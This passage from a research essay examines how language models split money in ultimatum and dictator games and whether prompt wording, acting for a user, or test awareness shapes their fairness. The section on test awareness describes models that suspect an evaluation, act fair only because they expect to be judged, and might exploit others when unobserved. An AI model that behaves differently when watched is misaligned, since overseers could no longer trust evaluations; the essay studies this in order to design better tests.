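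Wording thus affects how much a model gives more than it affects whether the model starts from an even split. The offer gap is more sensitive to wording because it depends on two amounts, and a phrase can change one without changing the other. Experimenters who measure the gap should report how it varies across many closely matched pairs of prompts.

### Playing for itself or for a user

In most of these experiments, the prompt tells the model to divide its own money, which it can't actually spend. Outside experiments, a model usually handles someone else's money. Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game included both the model's own money and someone else's.

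Llama 3.3 70B's offers were about 72 percentage points lower, on average, when it advised a person than when it played for itself. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that, with 10 dollars to divide and another AI as the responder, its offer was 92 percent when it played for itself and 20 percent when it gave advice. The distilled DeepSeek model's offers fell by 13 points, GPT-5 mini's by 10 and the smaller Llama's by 5. Gemma's and Mistral's hardly changed.

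The difference averaged 72 points but varied widely. When the responder was a person and the sum was 10 dollars, the larger Llama offered roughly all of it when playing for itself and advised people to offer almost nothing. At 10,000 dollars, the paper's most detailed regression estimates the two offers at 32 and 34 percent, which leaves almost no difference.

The prompts differed in wording as well as ownership. Those that asked for advice introduced the split as "an economic problem", and the others didn't. That phrase might lead a model to give the textbook economics answer, which is to offer very little. A cleaner test would use the phrase in both versions or in neither.

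Even so, ownership could plausibly matter by itself. A model loses nothing by giving away imaginary money, but a user's money belongs to someone the model has learned to help. So its generosity with its own imaginary money may be weak evidence of how it would act for a client. For example, a model that gives half its money to a powerless partner might still advise a landlord to concede nothing to a tenant.

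However, advice isn't always selfish. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 advised dictators to give away 64 percent. Araujo and Uhlig didn't run a dictator game, so their results can't show whether acting for a user changes the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers or just lowers offers in both games.

### What people expect from a model acting for someone

A model might be right to behave differently when it represents a user, if people expected it to. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate how socially appropriate each whole-pound split of 10 pounds was in a dictator game. Half read that a person had made the decision, and the other half that the person had delegated it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, which encouraged them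 to report what they thought others believed rather than their own opinion.

People in both groups rated the even split as the most appropriate choice. They judged a model that had been delegated the decision more harshly than a person for eight of the eleven splits, including every split that favored the dictator.

They also rated the even split as less appropriate when it came from a model, by about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. This was nearly as large as the biggest difference for any split. Part of the objection may be to a model making the decision at all, since half is a fair share.

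In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the US judged refusals of offers in the ultimatum game. They considered it no less appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. They were more tolerant of people who refused a generous offer from a model than of people who refused the same offer from a person. For low offers, the difference was not significant.

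How people act may differ from what they call appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou cite two 2025 studies, by Dvorak and colleagues and by Borthakur and colleagues, in which people were more likely to reject an unfair offer from an AI than from a person. A strategically fair model should account for this, because the best selfish offer may be higher than the 40 percent or so that works between people if the responder knows that the proposer is a model. A model that offers half could therefore be trying to avoid rejection rather than to be generous.

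### Test awareness as hidden enforcement

In a dictator game, the recipient cannot retaliate, but the experimenter still can. Developers can retrain a model whose behavior they dislike, restrict it or decide not to release it, and models may have learned this from their training text. If a model shares because it expects someone to judge its choices, its fairness is strategic even in a dictator game.

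Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. In many economic games, the prompt itself indicates that the model is being studied. Li and Shirado tell the model at the start of the system prompt that it is participating in a study, and the Indian instructions open with "Welcome to this study of decision-making".

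Being watched may affect the results, since the chatbots that Mei and colleagues tested became more generous when the prompt said that a third party would observe them. Being told about an observer differs from suspecting one, but either could lead a model to expect to be judged.

Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model more generous, though. In one published example of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 considered whether the experiment was testing if participants would follow the "rational advice". It treated this as a reason to offer 1 rupee, although it eventually offered 5. A model may be looking for the answer the experimenter wants, which could be an even split in one study and the smallest possible offer in another. This might contribute to the difference between R1's two dictator results, since only the Indian instructions hinted at a correct answer.

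Models also share when a prompt doesn't mention a study. Araujo and Uhlig's prompts contained only the sum, the other player and the rule about refusals, and several models still offered more than half. Einwiller and colleagues' example prompt asks the model to divide money "between you and a participant", and the word "participant" hints at a study less strongly than an explicit mention would. Yet any prompt that asks a model to split 10 dollars with a stranger looks rather like an experiment, so leaving out the word "study" may not do much to hide the test.

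High dictator gifts and steady last-round cooperation are the results most open to the objection that the model feared the experimenter. A selfish model that expected its testers to reward even splits would give half in both games and have no offer gap, just like an intrinsically fair one. It would also keep cooperating in the last round, because its testers could still reward it when the other player no longer could. The model that Polachek and colleagues call Opus 4.1 gave powerless recipients almost nothing, so it can't have been trying to look generous in the dictator game, though it might have been trying to look rational.

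Promising the model privacy is unlikely to solve the problem. The Indian instructions assure participants of confidentiality, but a model cannot verify this, and the assurance sounds like part of an experiment.

A better test would put the same choice into ordinary work. For example, an agent might have to share limited computing time between its own job and another user's. In one version, the other user could cancel both jobs if dissatisfied, and in the other, they couldn't. If the agent shared equally in the labeled games but took more computing time for itself when the other user couldn't cancel, that would suggest its even splits had depended on knowing it was in a test.

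### Do the games predict behavior elsewhere?

The evidence is mixed on whether people's choices in economic games predict their behavior elsewhere. Li and Shirado cite a 2014 study by Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand, which found that people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and that their choices correlated with helpful behavior in real life. Willingness to punish was also consistent across games. Ma is more cautious about the dictator game, calling it a somewhat artificial situation with few real-world parallels. Some studies Ma cites found a modest correlation between choices in experiments and behavior outside them, while others found none.

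Models don't always show even the first kind of consistency. In Li and Shirado's experiments, DeepSeek-V3 gave almost as much as GPT-4o in the dictator game, but it hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4o nearly always did. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since V3 may have been willing to share but unwilling to risk being exploited. Still, giving in the dictator game is a poor guide to cooperation with someone who might not cooperate in return.

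Sensitivity to wording also limits how well a game's results can predict other behavior. By a standard result in psychological testing, if two versions of a test correlate at *r* and the differences between them are random, neither can be expected to correlate with anything else at more than √*r*. If the offer gaps from two sets of instructions correlated at 0.25 across models, the gap from one set could correlate with behavior at work at no more than 0.5. GPT-4's gap changed so much between two sets of instructions that the limit may be low. Averaging over many wordings would raise the limit.

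Training on extended teamwork changed how Zarov and colleagues' model played a short public goods game, which partly links games to longer tasks. This result does not show whether one could have told from the game how the model treated others at work.

To test whether offer gaps predict behavior at work, researchers could measure the gaps in several models and then have the same models run a small business for a simulated month. Each model would negotiate with one supplier who could leave at any time and another bound by a contract. The difference between the terms it gave them would be the workplace equivalent of the offer gap. The comparison would need many models, because with only ten, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Researchers would also need to record how often the models suspected a test in each setting, because a model that recognizes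 the game as an experiment but treats the business as real could be fair in the game and exploit the bound supplier in the business.
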